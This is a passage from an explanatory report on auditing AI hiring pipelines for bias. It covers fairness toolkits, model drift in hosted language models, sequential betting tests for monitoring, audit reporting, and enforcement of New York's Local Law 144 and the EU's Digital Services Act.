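The thresholds in these tools have already misled people. Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, found none, and took 0.8 from AIF360. Fairlearn's developers had good reason to leave one out, since the right threshold depends on the decision. The instructions for Audit-AI, a library published by the hiring vendor pymetrics, wrongly described a ratio of 0.8 as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC".

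By default, Aequitas applied the range from 0.8 to 1.25 to error rates as well as selection rates. A system that wrongly rejects 1 per cent of qualified people in one group and 1.3 per cent in another has a ratio of 1.3 and fails. A system with rates of 40 and 48 per cent has a ratio of 1.2 and passes, although the gap is 8 percentage points rather than 0.3. An auditor who uses Aequitas should replace the default range with thresholds from the audit criteria.

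Users also have trouble with more basic questions. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) examined 204 public software projects that used at least one of 13 fairness libraries, and 4,212 problem reports and comments about the libraries. Users often didn't know how to apply the libraries or how to check the results after trying to reduce bias, and they struggled to decide what fairness meant in their case. Many of the projects were learning exercises, so professional auditors may do better. But *From Literature to Practice* (2024), which assessed fairness-testing tools for use in industry, also found that many were hard to use and had too few instructions. Fairlearn and AIF360 are probably among the easier ones. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) chose to study them because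 earlier research by Lee and Singh had rated them among the most useful and best documented.

These libraries are dangerous partly because they also contain functions that change results. Das and colleagues describe a method in the EthicML library that flips some predictions at random until the groups have equal selection rates. In hiring, that would mean inviting or rejecting some people at random because of their group. An auditor should use only the measuring functions and leave repairs to the employer, because someone who adjusts a system can't then audit it independently.

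Buying a different tool doesn't guarantee a fairer system. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) tested several programs that build models automatically, using six data sets about hiring and employees. None of the programs produced fair models for every data set, and all the models were fair on only one data set. Each program calculated its own fairness figures, so the study can't fully separate differences between the models from differences in measurement. An employer should therefore test its own model with one fixed set of measures, whichever program built it.

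### The same model and audit code, with a different result

An auditor who uses the right library correctly can still get a result that doesn't match the live system if the two round numbers differently. Companies often run language models with coarser rounding to save money, which slightly changes the scores and can move people across a cut-off. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, measured this effect on audits of public data about income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmissions.

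One experiment changed only the arithmetic and kept the model file identical. Switching to a common faster setting changed 41 of a small language model's 204,204 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another. Only about 22 of the changed decisions were the same on both. In the tests planned in advance, no audit results changed except for one borderline case when the data were weighted to represent the population.

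Larger changes in how a company runs a model had larger effects. In a task that predicted who was employed, a model with 24 billion parameters selected 54 per cent of people when the researchers compressed it to 8 bits, up from 45 per cent. The gap in selection rates between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points, which met a 5-point limit that the uncompressed version had exceeded. But when the researchers adjusted the cut-off so that both versions selected the same number of people, the compressed model exceeded the limit too, so the test did not show that it was fairer.

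No result under the four-fifths rule changed in any of the experiments. At the planned cut-offs, the only passes or fails that changed were too close to the limit for the sample to settle, so an auditor who reports confidence intervals would have treated them as uncertain anyway. For the hiring audit, it is enough for the auditor to test the scoring model through the vendor's live service, or to have the vendor state its hardware, software and number format and then use the same ones. Zhang and Chu also recommend deciding before the test which configurations count, so that nobody can try several and report the one that passes.

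### Which tool for which task

For the hiring audit, a combination of the following would cover most of the work:

| Task | Tool or framework | What it leaves to the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the audit | Raji and colleagues' process, with the NIST framework as a list of topics | Precise criteria and thresholds |
| Check a vendor's procedures | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and its scope | Whether the product works |
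| Look for known harms | AI Incident Database | Harms that nobody has reported; interviews with applicants |
| Compare who gets an interview | Fairlearn, with the job as a control feature | A complete list of applicants; significance tests |
| Show the uncertainty in a ratio | The R package fairmetrics | Whether the groups are large enough to judge |
| Compare more than two results | The Python library FairMetrics | Which results count as favourable |
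| Find the stage where a gap arises | Fairlearn, once for each stage | Joining the records; finding the cause |
| Follow data between systems | OpenLineage | Traces of individual decisions |
| Test the summaries | Inspect, with answers taken from the résumés | Whether recruiters rely on the summaries |
| Explore a future chat assistant | Petri | Reading the conversations; measuring how often problems occur |
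| Test the human review | Planted applications in the review queue | Designing the test and protecting the recruiters' privacy |

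## Repeating the audit as the system changes

The impact ratio of 0.72 applies to applicants processed by parser 5.2 and scoring model 3.1, with a cut-off of 60 and recruiters who seldom opened a résumé. The employer has since moved to parser 5.3, so the ratio may already be wrong.

A finding can also become outdated when the employer hasn't replaced any part of the system. The vendor may change its hosted language model without changing the model's name. Redundancies may bring in applicants with longer career breaks, and recruiters may rely more on the summaries over time. In Barcelona, the shortlisting gap between men and women shrank from 6.5 percentage points to 1.3 in five years, so an audit of the first year would not have been accurate for the last.

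### The same test over 13 months

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured how quickly this happens with hosted language models. Models from five providers read a pitch for a start-up and decided whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, only the founder's gender, origin and university varied. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in total.

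Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated name a year later. This table shows how much each characteristic changed the amount it invested, in standard deviations:

| Characteristic | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | +0.47 | +0.37 | +0.38 |
| Female founder | +0.18 | +0.22 | +0.18 |
| French rather than White American name | +0.30 | 0.00 | +0.07 |
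| Chinese rather than US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British rather than US university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The advantage of an elite university fell from €16,950 to €12,966. Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini tested changed more than chance would explain (*p* = 0.005), but no single change was significant after correction in the analysis that accounted for having only 36 founder names. The cause remains unknown because the 2025 records don't show which model answered.

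Other evidence suggests that silent changes happen but vary by provider. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses through which customers reach a model, and compared the probabilities that each model gave to possible next words. In just over four months they found 37 suspected changes, none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They set their alarm to ignore small shifts and watched for only part of Facchini's year, so GPT-4.1 may still have changed.

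Providers gave less notice of model changes than a yearly audit would need. OpenAI and Mistral promise six months before they retire a generally available model, Anthropic promises 60 days, and Google states no minimum for stable models. In the two cases where Facchini could check the promise, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months instead of six. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced the switch in a changelog, but the model's answers did not show it. None of the public contracts guaranteed a stable model, though large customers may have negotiated better terms.

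### Does bias outlast the model?

Facchini concludes that bias is common to a whole class of models, but an audit provides evidence about only one model on one date. The advantage for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs, including those of the successor models. In a further test with six models and six pitches, the advantage was statistically significant in 33 of 36 combinations.

Its size and form changed, however. DeepSeek's older model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, the gap in amounts fell from about €30,400 to €9,400. An auditor who checked only those amounts would have reported an improvement. The study tested the old and new models from DeepSeek, Google and Mistral a year apart, so it can't separate the effect of a new model from other changes during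 that year.

The claim that bias persists is much weaker for race and gender in hiring. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of applications that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured applicants with distinctively white names by 2.12 percentage points. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black applicants. The advantage for men also disappeared or reversed. Only one model dates from 2023, so the starting point is uncertain, but the later models clearly differ from that model.

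*When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) found no steady trend in bias across five generations of GPT models, and some biases faded and then returned. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that the direction of gender bias may depend on how the task and the job advertisement are worded.

Facchini chose elite education partly because the effect was large and appeared in every model, which makes it a favourable case for the theory. The paper proposes auditing a class of models, so that the evidence still applies after a model is replaced. That would be risky for hiring. An employer that replaces its language model should assume that neither the size nor the direction of a bias carries over.

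### Which changes call for which test

A yearly audit is too late for some changes and unnecessary for others, so it makes sense to tie the work to the change:

| Response | Changes in the hiring pipeline |
|---|---|
| Full audit | A new purpose, such as promotions; a new country or type of job; a new scoring model; an end to human review; an alert that nobody can explain; a year since the last full audit |
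| Test of one module and its downstream effects | A new parser, language model or prompt; a cut-off outside the tested range; a vendor's notice that it will retire or redirect a model |
| Monitoring alone | A cut-off within the tested range; new recruiters with the same training and instructions; more applicants of the usual kind |

The yearly limit matters because ten small changes can each pass a test and still add up to a different system.

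Legal timetables are looser. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit for up to a year. California's rules on automated decisions took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency. The National Law Review reports that they require a risk assessment at least every three years and an update within 45 days of a material change. The EU's AI Act imposes duties when a system undergoes a "substantial modification", but CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that EU officials were still writing guidelines on the term in June.

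When the parser is updated to version 5.3, the auditor runs the saved résumés of the 1,000 applicants through it, then reruns the scoring model on the new fields. Suppose 294 of 600 people in group A and 180 of 400 in group B now pass the cut-off, instead of 285 and 153. The ratio of group B's pass rate to group A's rises from 0.81 to 0.92. But 36 more applications reach the recruiters, and if the employer raises the cut-off to reduce their workload, the improvement may disappear. The summaries also need testing, because they use the same fields.

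If the employer wants to move the cut-off, the auditor can use saved scores to work out who would pass at the new one. Suppose that, among people with a score, the ratio is 0.97 at 55, 0.90 at 60 and 0.77 at 65, with no unexpected values between 55 and 60. The employer could then move the cut-off within that range, with the usual approval and monitoring. Raising it to 65 would require a test that includes the recruiters' choices among the smaller group who pass.

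When the employer switches to a new language model, the auditor gives the old and new models the same 200 invented résumés and compares their mistakes about career breaks. The employer should then show recruiters the new summaries for a random half of applications at first, and compare their decisions on the two halves. If the new model also recommends whom to invite, it has a new purpose, and the pipeline needs a full audit.

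To catch changes the vendor doesn't announce, the employer can send the model the same saved inputs every week and look for shifts in the summaries. Chauvin and colleagues' method is more sensitive and would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities it needs. The method also doesn't show whether a change affects fairness, so the employer should test the summaries when it detects one.

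### Why a weekly test raises false alarms

Monitoring also has to cover outcomes, since applicants and recruiters can change while every module stays the same. The obvious method is to run the usual 5 per cent significance test every Friday. But even if the pipeline treats both groups equally, each week's new data have a 5 per cent chance of triggering a false alarm. Over a year, the chance of at least one is

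1 − 0.95⁵² = 93 per cent.

Testing all the data so far, instead of only the latest week's, reduces false alarms but doesn't eliminate them. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports a simulation that checked a growing data set up to 100 times and stopped at the first significant result. It found a non-existent effect in 37.6 per cent of runs. With endless checking, a false alarm becomes practically certain.

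Dashboards with a fixed threshold have a similar weakness, because chance alone can push the gap between groups over the threshold when there are few applicants. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that plots each group's results live and issues a warning as soon as the gap crosses a threshold the user has set. This is useful for spotting a sudden change, and the program can smooth its estimates to reduce false warnings.

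### Auditing by betting

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test that the employer can check after every decision. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the system favours one group. If the system treats the groups equally, the gambler has no advantage and probably won't get rich, so a large fortune is evidence of unequal treatment.

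For the hiring pipeline, the monitor takes one applicant from each group for the same job. *Y* is 1 if the employer invites the person and 0 if it doesn't. After pair *t*, the gambler's money is

*K*(*t*) = *K*(*t* − 1) × [1 + *λ* × (*Y*(A) − *Y*(B))], with *K*(0) = 1.

The stake, *λ*, is the share of the money at risk. The monitor has to set it before seeing the result. Chugg and colleagues adjust it after each pair, but a fixed stake of 0.2 is enough to show how the method works:

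| Pair | Group A | Group B | Multiply by | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invited | Not invited | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 2 | Not invited | Not invited | 1 | 1.20 |
| 3 | Invited | Not invited | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| 4 | Not invited | Invited | 0.8 | 1.15 |
| 5 | Invited | Invited | 1 | 1.15 |

The monitor raises an alert when the money reaches 1/0.05 = 20. Suppose that after some months the employer has invited only the person from group A in 98 pairs and only the person from group B in 67. The money is then 1.2⁹⁸ × 0.8⁶⁷ = 18.5. The next pair in which only the person from group A gets an invitation raises it to 22.2 and triggers the alert.

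The guarantee against false alarms holds because the game is fair. If both groups have the same chance of an invitation, the average of *Y*(A) − *Y*(B) is zero, so no bet changes the gambler's expected money, whatever the stake. Suppose the gambler plans to stop on reaching 20. The average result must still be 1, and the money can never fall below zero. If the gambler reached 20 in more than one game in 20, those wins alone would push the average above 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5 per cent, however often the employer checks and whatever its reason for stopping.

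A betting test takes longer to detect a gap than a single ordinary test. With selection rates of 19 and 13.75 per cent, this gambler would typically need about 600 pairs. The job with 1,000 applicants could supply only 400, although a single test of all its applicants found a significant gap. In the simulations in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, betting tests detected a real effect in about 20 per cent of studies by the time each group had 200 people, compared with 52 per cent for an ordinary test planned for that size. A full audit of a fixed period should therefore keep the ordinary test. When checks are repeated, however, betting can be faster. On credit and census data, Chugg and colleagues' method usually detected unfairness sooner than repeated tests corrected for the number of checks.

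The employer has to settle some details in advance:

- **Direction.** The gambler above would lose money if the system favoured group B. To watch both directions, the employer can run two games and raise the threshold for each to 40.
- **Number of games.** Ten separate games for ten jobs each carry a 5 per cent risk. A threshold of 200 for each keeps the total risk at 5 per cent.
- **Restarts.** A gambler who has lost most of the money during a fair period reacts slowly to a new problem. Starting again after each change of module helps, but each restart adds another 5 per cent risk.
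- **Tolerance.** The formula tests for exactly equal rates, while the fairness criterion allows a ratio of 0.8. Replacing *Y*(A) with 0.8 × *Y*(A) solves this, but because 0.72 is close to 0.8, the gambler's advantage is then tiny. At the rates above, a stake of 0.2 would be too high, and the money would typically shrink. Even with the best fixed stake, about 0.07, the gambler would typically need about 6,000 pairs.

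Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, found the same difficulty with another test that allows a tolerance. The test often ended without a verdict when the true gap was close to the limit. It can also stop early in the system's favour, but they don't claim an exact guarantee for its error rate. The betting test can't stop early in the system's favour, so the absence of an alert doesn't show that the system is fair.

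### Who receives the alert

An alert should go at the same time to the outside auditor and the head of recruitment, who can change the cut-off or suspend the scoring model. If only the employer receives it, the employer can ignore it or restart the test. The audit trail should record the alert automatically.

The employer's staff should first check for missing applications or group data, then look in the audit trail for recent changes. If a new module version looks responsible, they can return to the old one while they test it. If they find no cause within, say, two weeks, the employer should hold further rejections until recruiters have fully reviewed them, and commission a full audit. When staff find a fault, they should look for everyone it affected and reopen those applications if the job is still available. The head of recruitment should close the alert only with a written reason that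 the auditor can read.

A serious objection to constant monitoring by the operator is that it can displace independent audit. An employer with a live dashboard may see little reason to pay an outsider, and a regulator may accept a year without alerts as proof of fairness. But the employer chose what to measure. A monitor that compares men with women would not show how the system treats people with career breaks, and one that tracked only the amounts in DeepSeek's case would have missed the growing gap in who got funded.

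Facchini defines an audit as the work of someone other than the system's maker, but also advises organisations that use hosted models to audit them continuously. The advice is sound if "audit" there means monitoring. An employer can notice when a model changes between an outsider's yearly visits. But the employer also configured the pipeline and has an interest in the result, so its own checks can't replace an independent audit. Chugg and colleagues also list auditor independence among the problems that their statistical methods don't solve.

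The employer can run the monitor as long as the outside auditor controls the rules. The auditor should choose the groups, stakes and thresholds before the data arrive, approve every restart, and receive the decisions as well as the alerts. At the yearly audit, the auditor can then recalculate the gambler's money from the original records and test for problems that the monitor was not set up to find.

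## Reporting the audit and judging whether it can be trusted

The auditor's last task is to write a report that people who took no part in the audit can check. Its readers may include rejected applicants, the vendors' lawyers and next year's auditor, and few of them will see the logs.

### What the report has to contain

| The report states | For the hiring pipeline |
|---|---|
| Criteria | An impact ratio of at least 0.8 for each job, or a justification; a recruiter opens the full résumé before every rejection |
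| System and boundary | Parser 5.2, scoring model 3.1, cut-off 60, language model with prompt 9, recruiters' review; from the upload to the interview invitation |
| Access | Logs from the employer and its vendors; reruns of the parser and scoring model; no access to training data |
| Data and gaps | 1,000 applications for one job; 5,120 rejections, 17 of them missing from the review log |
| Methods | Selection rates, significance test, reruns with corrected dates, software versions |
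| Results | Numbers of people as well as percentages, with confidence intervals |
| Not examined | Differences between people with and without career breaks; job offers after the interview |
| Employer's reply | In full, next to the findings |
| Remedies | A check for blank required fields; new decisions for the 22 people whose qualifications the parser missed; a person and a deadline for each |
| Dates | Evidence from January to June 2026; valid until a module changes, and for a year at most |

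The auditor added the words "for each job" to the first criterion during the audit. This change has to be in the report, because a reader might otherwise suspect the auditor of changing the test to suit the result.

The main finding might read:

> The employer invited 114 of 600 applicants in group A (19 per cent) and 55 of 400 in group B (13.75 per cent) to interview for this job. The impact ratio is 0.72 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.54 to 0.97), which is below the agreed threshold of 0.8, so the employer must justify the gap. The parser could not read 15 per cent of group B's files and 5 per cent of group A's, and its mistakes with dates caused most of the further gap at the scoring stage. Too few applicants reached the recruiter to show whether that stage added to the gap. The results apply to parser 5.2, scoring model 3.1 and a cut-off of 60. The employer has since replaced the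 parser.

This finding is uncertain because the interval extends above 0.8. The finding that recruiters left most résumés unopened is firmer because it comes from a count of every case in the queue. A single grade for the whole audit would hide that difference. The report should also list the criteria for which the records were inconclusive, since readers tend to assume that any criterion not mentioned was met.

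The Barcelona hiring audit is a good model for stating limits. Galdón-Clavell discloses that the funder restricted the audit to bias and fairness, and names privacy and governance as risks that nobody assessed. Galdón-Clavell also warns that the audit's most striking ratio, 0.295 for non-binary candidates compared with men, is based on only 285 records.

The employer should see a draft and correct factual errors, but should not be able to change the findings. The employer's reply is useful to readers even if it disputes every finding, because it commits the employer to a position that the next auditor can check.

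### What New York City requires

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial decision software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), so its law is the main test of whether compulsory audits work. Since July 2023, the law and its rules (City of New York, *Local Law 144 of 2021*, 2021) have required a yearly independent audit of any "automated employment decision tool" that an employer or employment agency in the city uses to screen people for jobs or promotion. A tool qualifies only if it produces a score, classification, ranking or recommendation and the employer either relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

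The law clearly covered the invented pipeline while its software rejected everyone below the cut-off. Now that there is a review queue, the employer could argue that the law no longer applies because recruiters give the score no more weight than the résumé. Yet recruiters reverse only 0.5 per cent of the rejections. The parser is probably exempt either way, because the rules exclude tools that only convert existing text, such as a résumé in a PDF.

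The auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law doesn't require figures on age or disability, which are at issue in the Workday case. If a tool gives only scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. In the hiring pipeline, 438 of 910 scored applicants reached 60, so the median is just below 60 and the ratio would be about 0.90. If the employer raised the cut-off to 65, the ratio among scored applicants would fall to 0.77, but the audited ratio would still be about 0.90.

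The employer has to post a summary on its website with the date, the source of the data, the number of people whose group is unknown, and each category's number of applicants, rate and ratio. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice has to explain how to request an alternative process, though the employer does not have to offer one.

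The law doesn't forbid using a tool with a low ratio. It doesn't require a significance test either, but readers can do one because the summary includes the number of people in each group. In the city's made-up example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.84, which looks safe, but if these were the only two groups, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1 per cent of the time. In the same example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

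The example also pools data from several employers, so a gap in one employer's jobs can disappear in the total. An employer may rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool.

### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students looked for audits and notices from 391 employers about five months after the city began enforcing the law. They found 18 audit reports (5 per cent) and 13 notices (3 per cent).

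It is unclear whether most of the other employers broke the law or none did. An employer with no posted audit might not use such software, or might have decided that its recruiters rely on it too little for the law to apply. It might still be looking for an auditor, have sent its notices by email, or have put the report somewhere hard to find. It might also be hiding an audit. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is true, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". The term is useful because these possibilities are easy to forget. Galdón-Clavell, for example, cites the study as showing that 5 per cent "of covered employers" had posted audits, but nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covered.

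The same discretion makes the published results hard to interpret. Nearly all the audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may treat groups fairly, but an employer with a poor ratio also has good reason not to publish it. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and points out that a discrimination case could cost far more. The published audits are therefore a selected sample and can't show how fair the city's hiring software is overall.

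### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and has relied mainly on complaints. In June 2025, its then commissioner told the City Council that the department had received few complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) also said that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the administration in office when the law passed had given it no new resources for enforcement.

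Six months later, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff had made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent of those about hiring software never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that hotline staff told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. Applicants also seldom know that software has scored them, so many with grounds to complain would never think of doing so. The small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers were following the law.

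The department had checked 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about the data, the methods and the independence of auditors. Nobody had fully investigated these possible breaches. All 32 companies had at least published an audit, so the comparison may be better evidence about the quality of the department's checks than about employers in general.

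The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly and to use interviews and demonstrations of the software. It declined to set up a process for finding breaches that no one has complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations in the review. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account of the main findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

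Enforcement may become stricter. The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division, and an early focus on areas that include algorithmic decisions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (October 2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. More investigators would help, but the department still has no list of the employers that use these tools. Requiring employers to register every tool, including those they consider exempt, would provide one.

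### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), and they give auditors much more to work with than New York's:

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Impact ratios for one tool | Every duty the Act places on the platform, and its voluntary commitments |
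| Access | No right to the vendor's data or systems | All necessary data, systems, test environments, staff and premises, including contractors' |
| Result | Figures with no pass mark | "Positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" for each duty |
| Consequences | The employer posts a summary | The report goes to the Commission, which may take enforcement action |

Better access has not guaranteed thorough audits. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) compared four first-round audit reports published in late 2024. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

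One of the rules bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. YouTube and Meta both received positive conclusions from their auditors. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had validated how the platform separates minors from adults, but they gave no method or accuracy figure. Meta's auditors took "reasonable certainty" to mean the age that users had entered themselves, so a child who lied about their age would count as an adult without affecting the audit result.

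TikTok's auditors were more candid about another rule, on users' control over recommendations. They wrote that they could not get enough evidence about all the changes to the recommendation software during the year. Solarova and colleagues observe that TikTok got negative conclusions where its auditors admitted such limits, while the other platforms got positive ones despite similar difficulties. This gives platforms an incentive to prefer auditors who don't mention missing evidence. The negative conclusions also seem at odds with the Commission's rules, under which auditors should conclude "negative" only when they are confident that the company broke a rule, and should give an explanation when the evidence doesn't allow a conclusion.

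The study covers only the public versions of the reports, so the confidential annexes may contain the missing figures. The researchers also favour their own method, in which auditors simulate users and record how the platform responds. Even so, readers cannot check a positive conclusion if the public report omits the accuracy figure behind it.

### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish

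Under both laws, the company that needs the audit normally chooses and pays the auditor. New York's rules bar anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or vendor, or who has a financial interest in either. They don't require auditors to have any qualification. The EU rules also require platforms to check whether an auditor has sold them related consulting, training or software. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but auditors may still favour a client because they want to be hired again. Solarova and colleagues mention rotating audit firms and state-funded auditors as neglected alternatives. Either would make an auditor's next contract depend less on a favourable report.

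The company can also influence the result through the criteria. Under the Commission's rules, the auditor chooses the methods without interference, but the criteria should build on the benchmarks the platform uses to monitor itself. If the platform meets a benchmark that the auditor thinks is poor, it still passes, with the conclusion "positive with comments". In the hiring audit, the employer could likewise propose testing only the scoring model, whose ratio is 0.90. The auditor should refuse, or put that restriction in the title of the report.

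In New York, the employer publishes its own summary, and no one collects the full reports centrally. The invented employer's contract should let the auditor publish the findings, with personal data and genuine trade secrets removed, and correct any misleading summary. Without these rights, the auditor could not respond if the employer published the 0.90 but left out the 0.72.

Accreditation covers competence and impartiality, but for audits of management systems rather than of impact ratios. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. It builds on an older standard that requires certifying bodies to be impartial and bars them from certifying a management system they helped to set up. It adds requirements on the auditors' knowledge of AI and the time an audit should take. An employer could ask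 whether the body that certified its scoring vendor is accredited to ISO/IEC 42006. The answer would help it judge the certificate, but would not show whether someone who calculates impact ratios is competent to do so.

### Whether an audit should question a system's purpose

Critics of AI audits object that even a competent, independent audit can give false assurance if it examines too narrow a question. Ragnedda and Ruiu warn of "bias laundering", in which a political choice about what to predict becomes a technical target, passes a compliance test and is then presented to the public with the authority of an audit. They propose adding a "power test" to existing assessments. The auditor would find out who chose the goal, who controls the data, model and contracts, who benefits, who bears the errors, and whether people can get a wrong decision corrected in time.

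These questions would change the hiring audit. The higher cut-off saved the employer time, but some applicants lost an interview and others had to go to the effort of appealing. An impact ratio of 1.0 would mean that the two groups shared these burdens equally, but the burdens could still be unjustified.

But narrow tests have advantages over a broader inquiry. Two auditors with the same records will both calculate 0.72, and next year's auditor can repeat the calculation to see whether the gap has shrunk. Two honest auditors may disagree about whether an employer should use software to reject people at all, and the employer can hire the one whose opinion it prefers. The Digital Services Act audits show how much conclusions can depend on an undefined phrase such as "reasonable certainty".

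It seems best to keep the narrow tests and add the parts of the power test that the auditor can settle from records. The auditor can establish who set the cut-off, that nobody had evidence for it, and that four of the nine successful appeals came after the employer had filled the job. It is for the employer's managers, regulators, courts and the public to judge whether the practice is acceptable, and they can do so better with those facts. A Dutch court made a judgement of this kind in 2020. Galdón-Clavell notes that the court ruled SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, unlawful under the European human right to respect for private life.

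### Whether audits change systems

The evidence that audits improve systems comes mostly from individual cases. Ojewale and colleagues write that early outside audits of facial recognition and criminal risk scores contributed to public campaigns and sometimes led to changes in the systems.

The best-documented case concerns software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++, and found that they made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. All three companies released new versions within months. Raji and Buolamwini then repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies that the first audit had not covered:

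| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The high error rates at Amazon and Kairos suggest that the first audit, rather than general progress in the field, prompted the improvements. This is not proof, because the researchers did not choose the companies at random and the three that improved may have tuned their software to the kind of photographs in the test. But the improvement would have been hard to see if the second audit had used a different test. In 2020 IBM went further and stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition. It cited mass surveillance and racial profiling, which are concerns about the software's purpose that measuring error rates could not settle.

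No comparable evidence exists for Local Law 144. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination in hiring, increased it, or made it harder to monitor. A public register that kept every audit of a tool would at least let them see whether the tool's ratios had changed from year to year.
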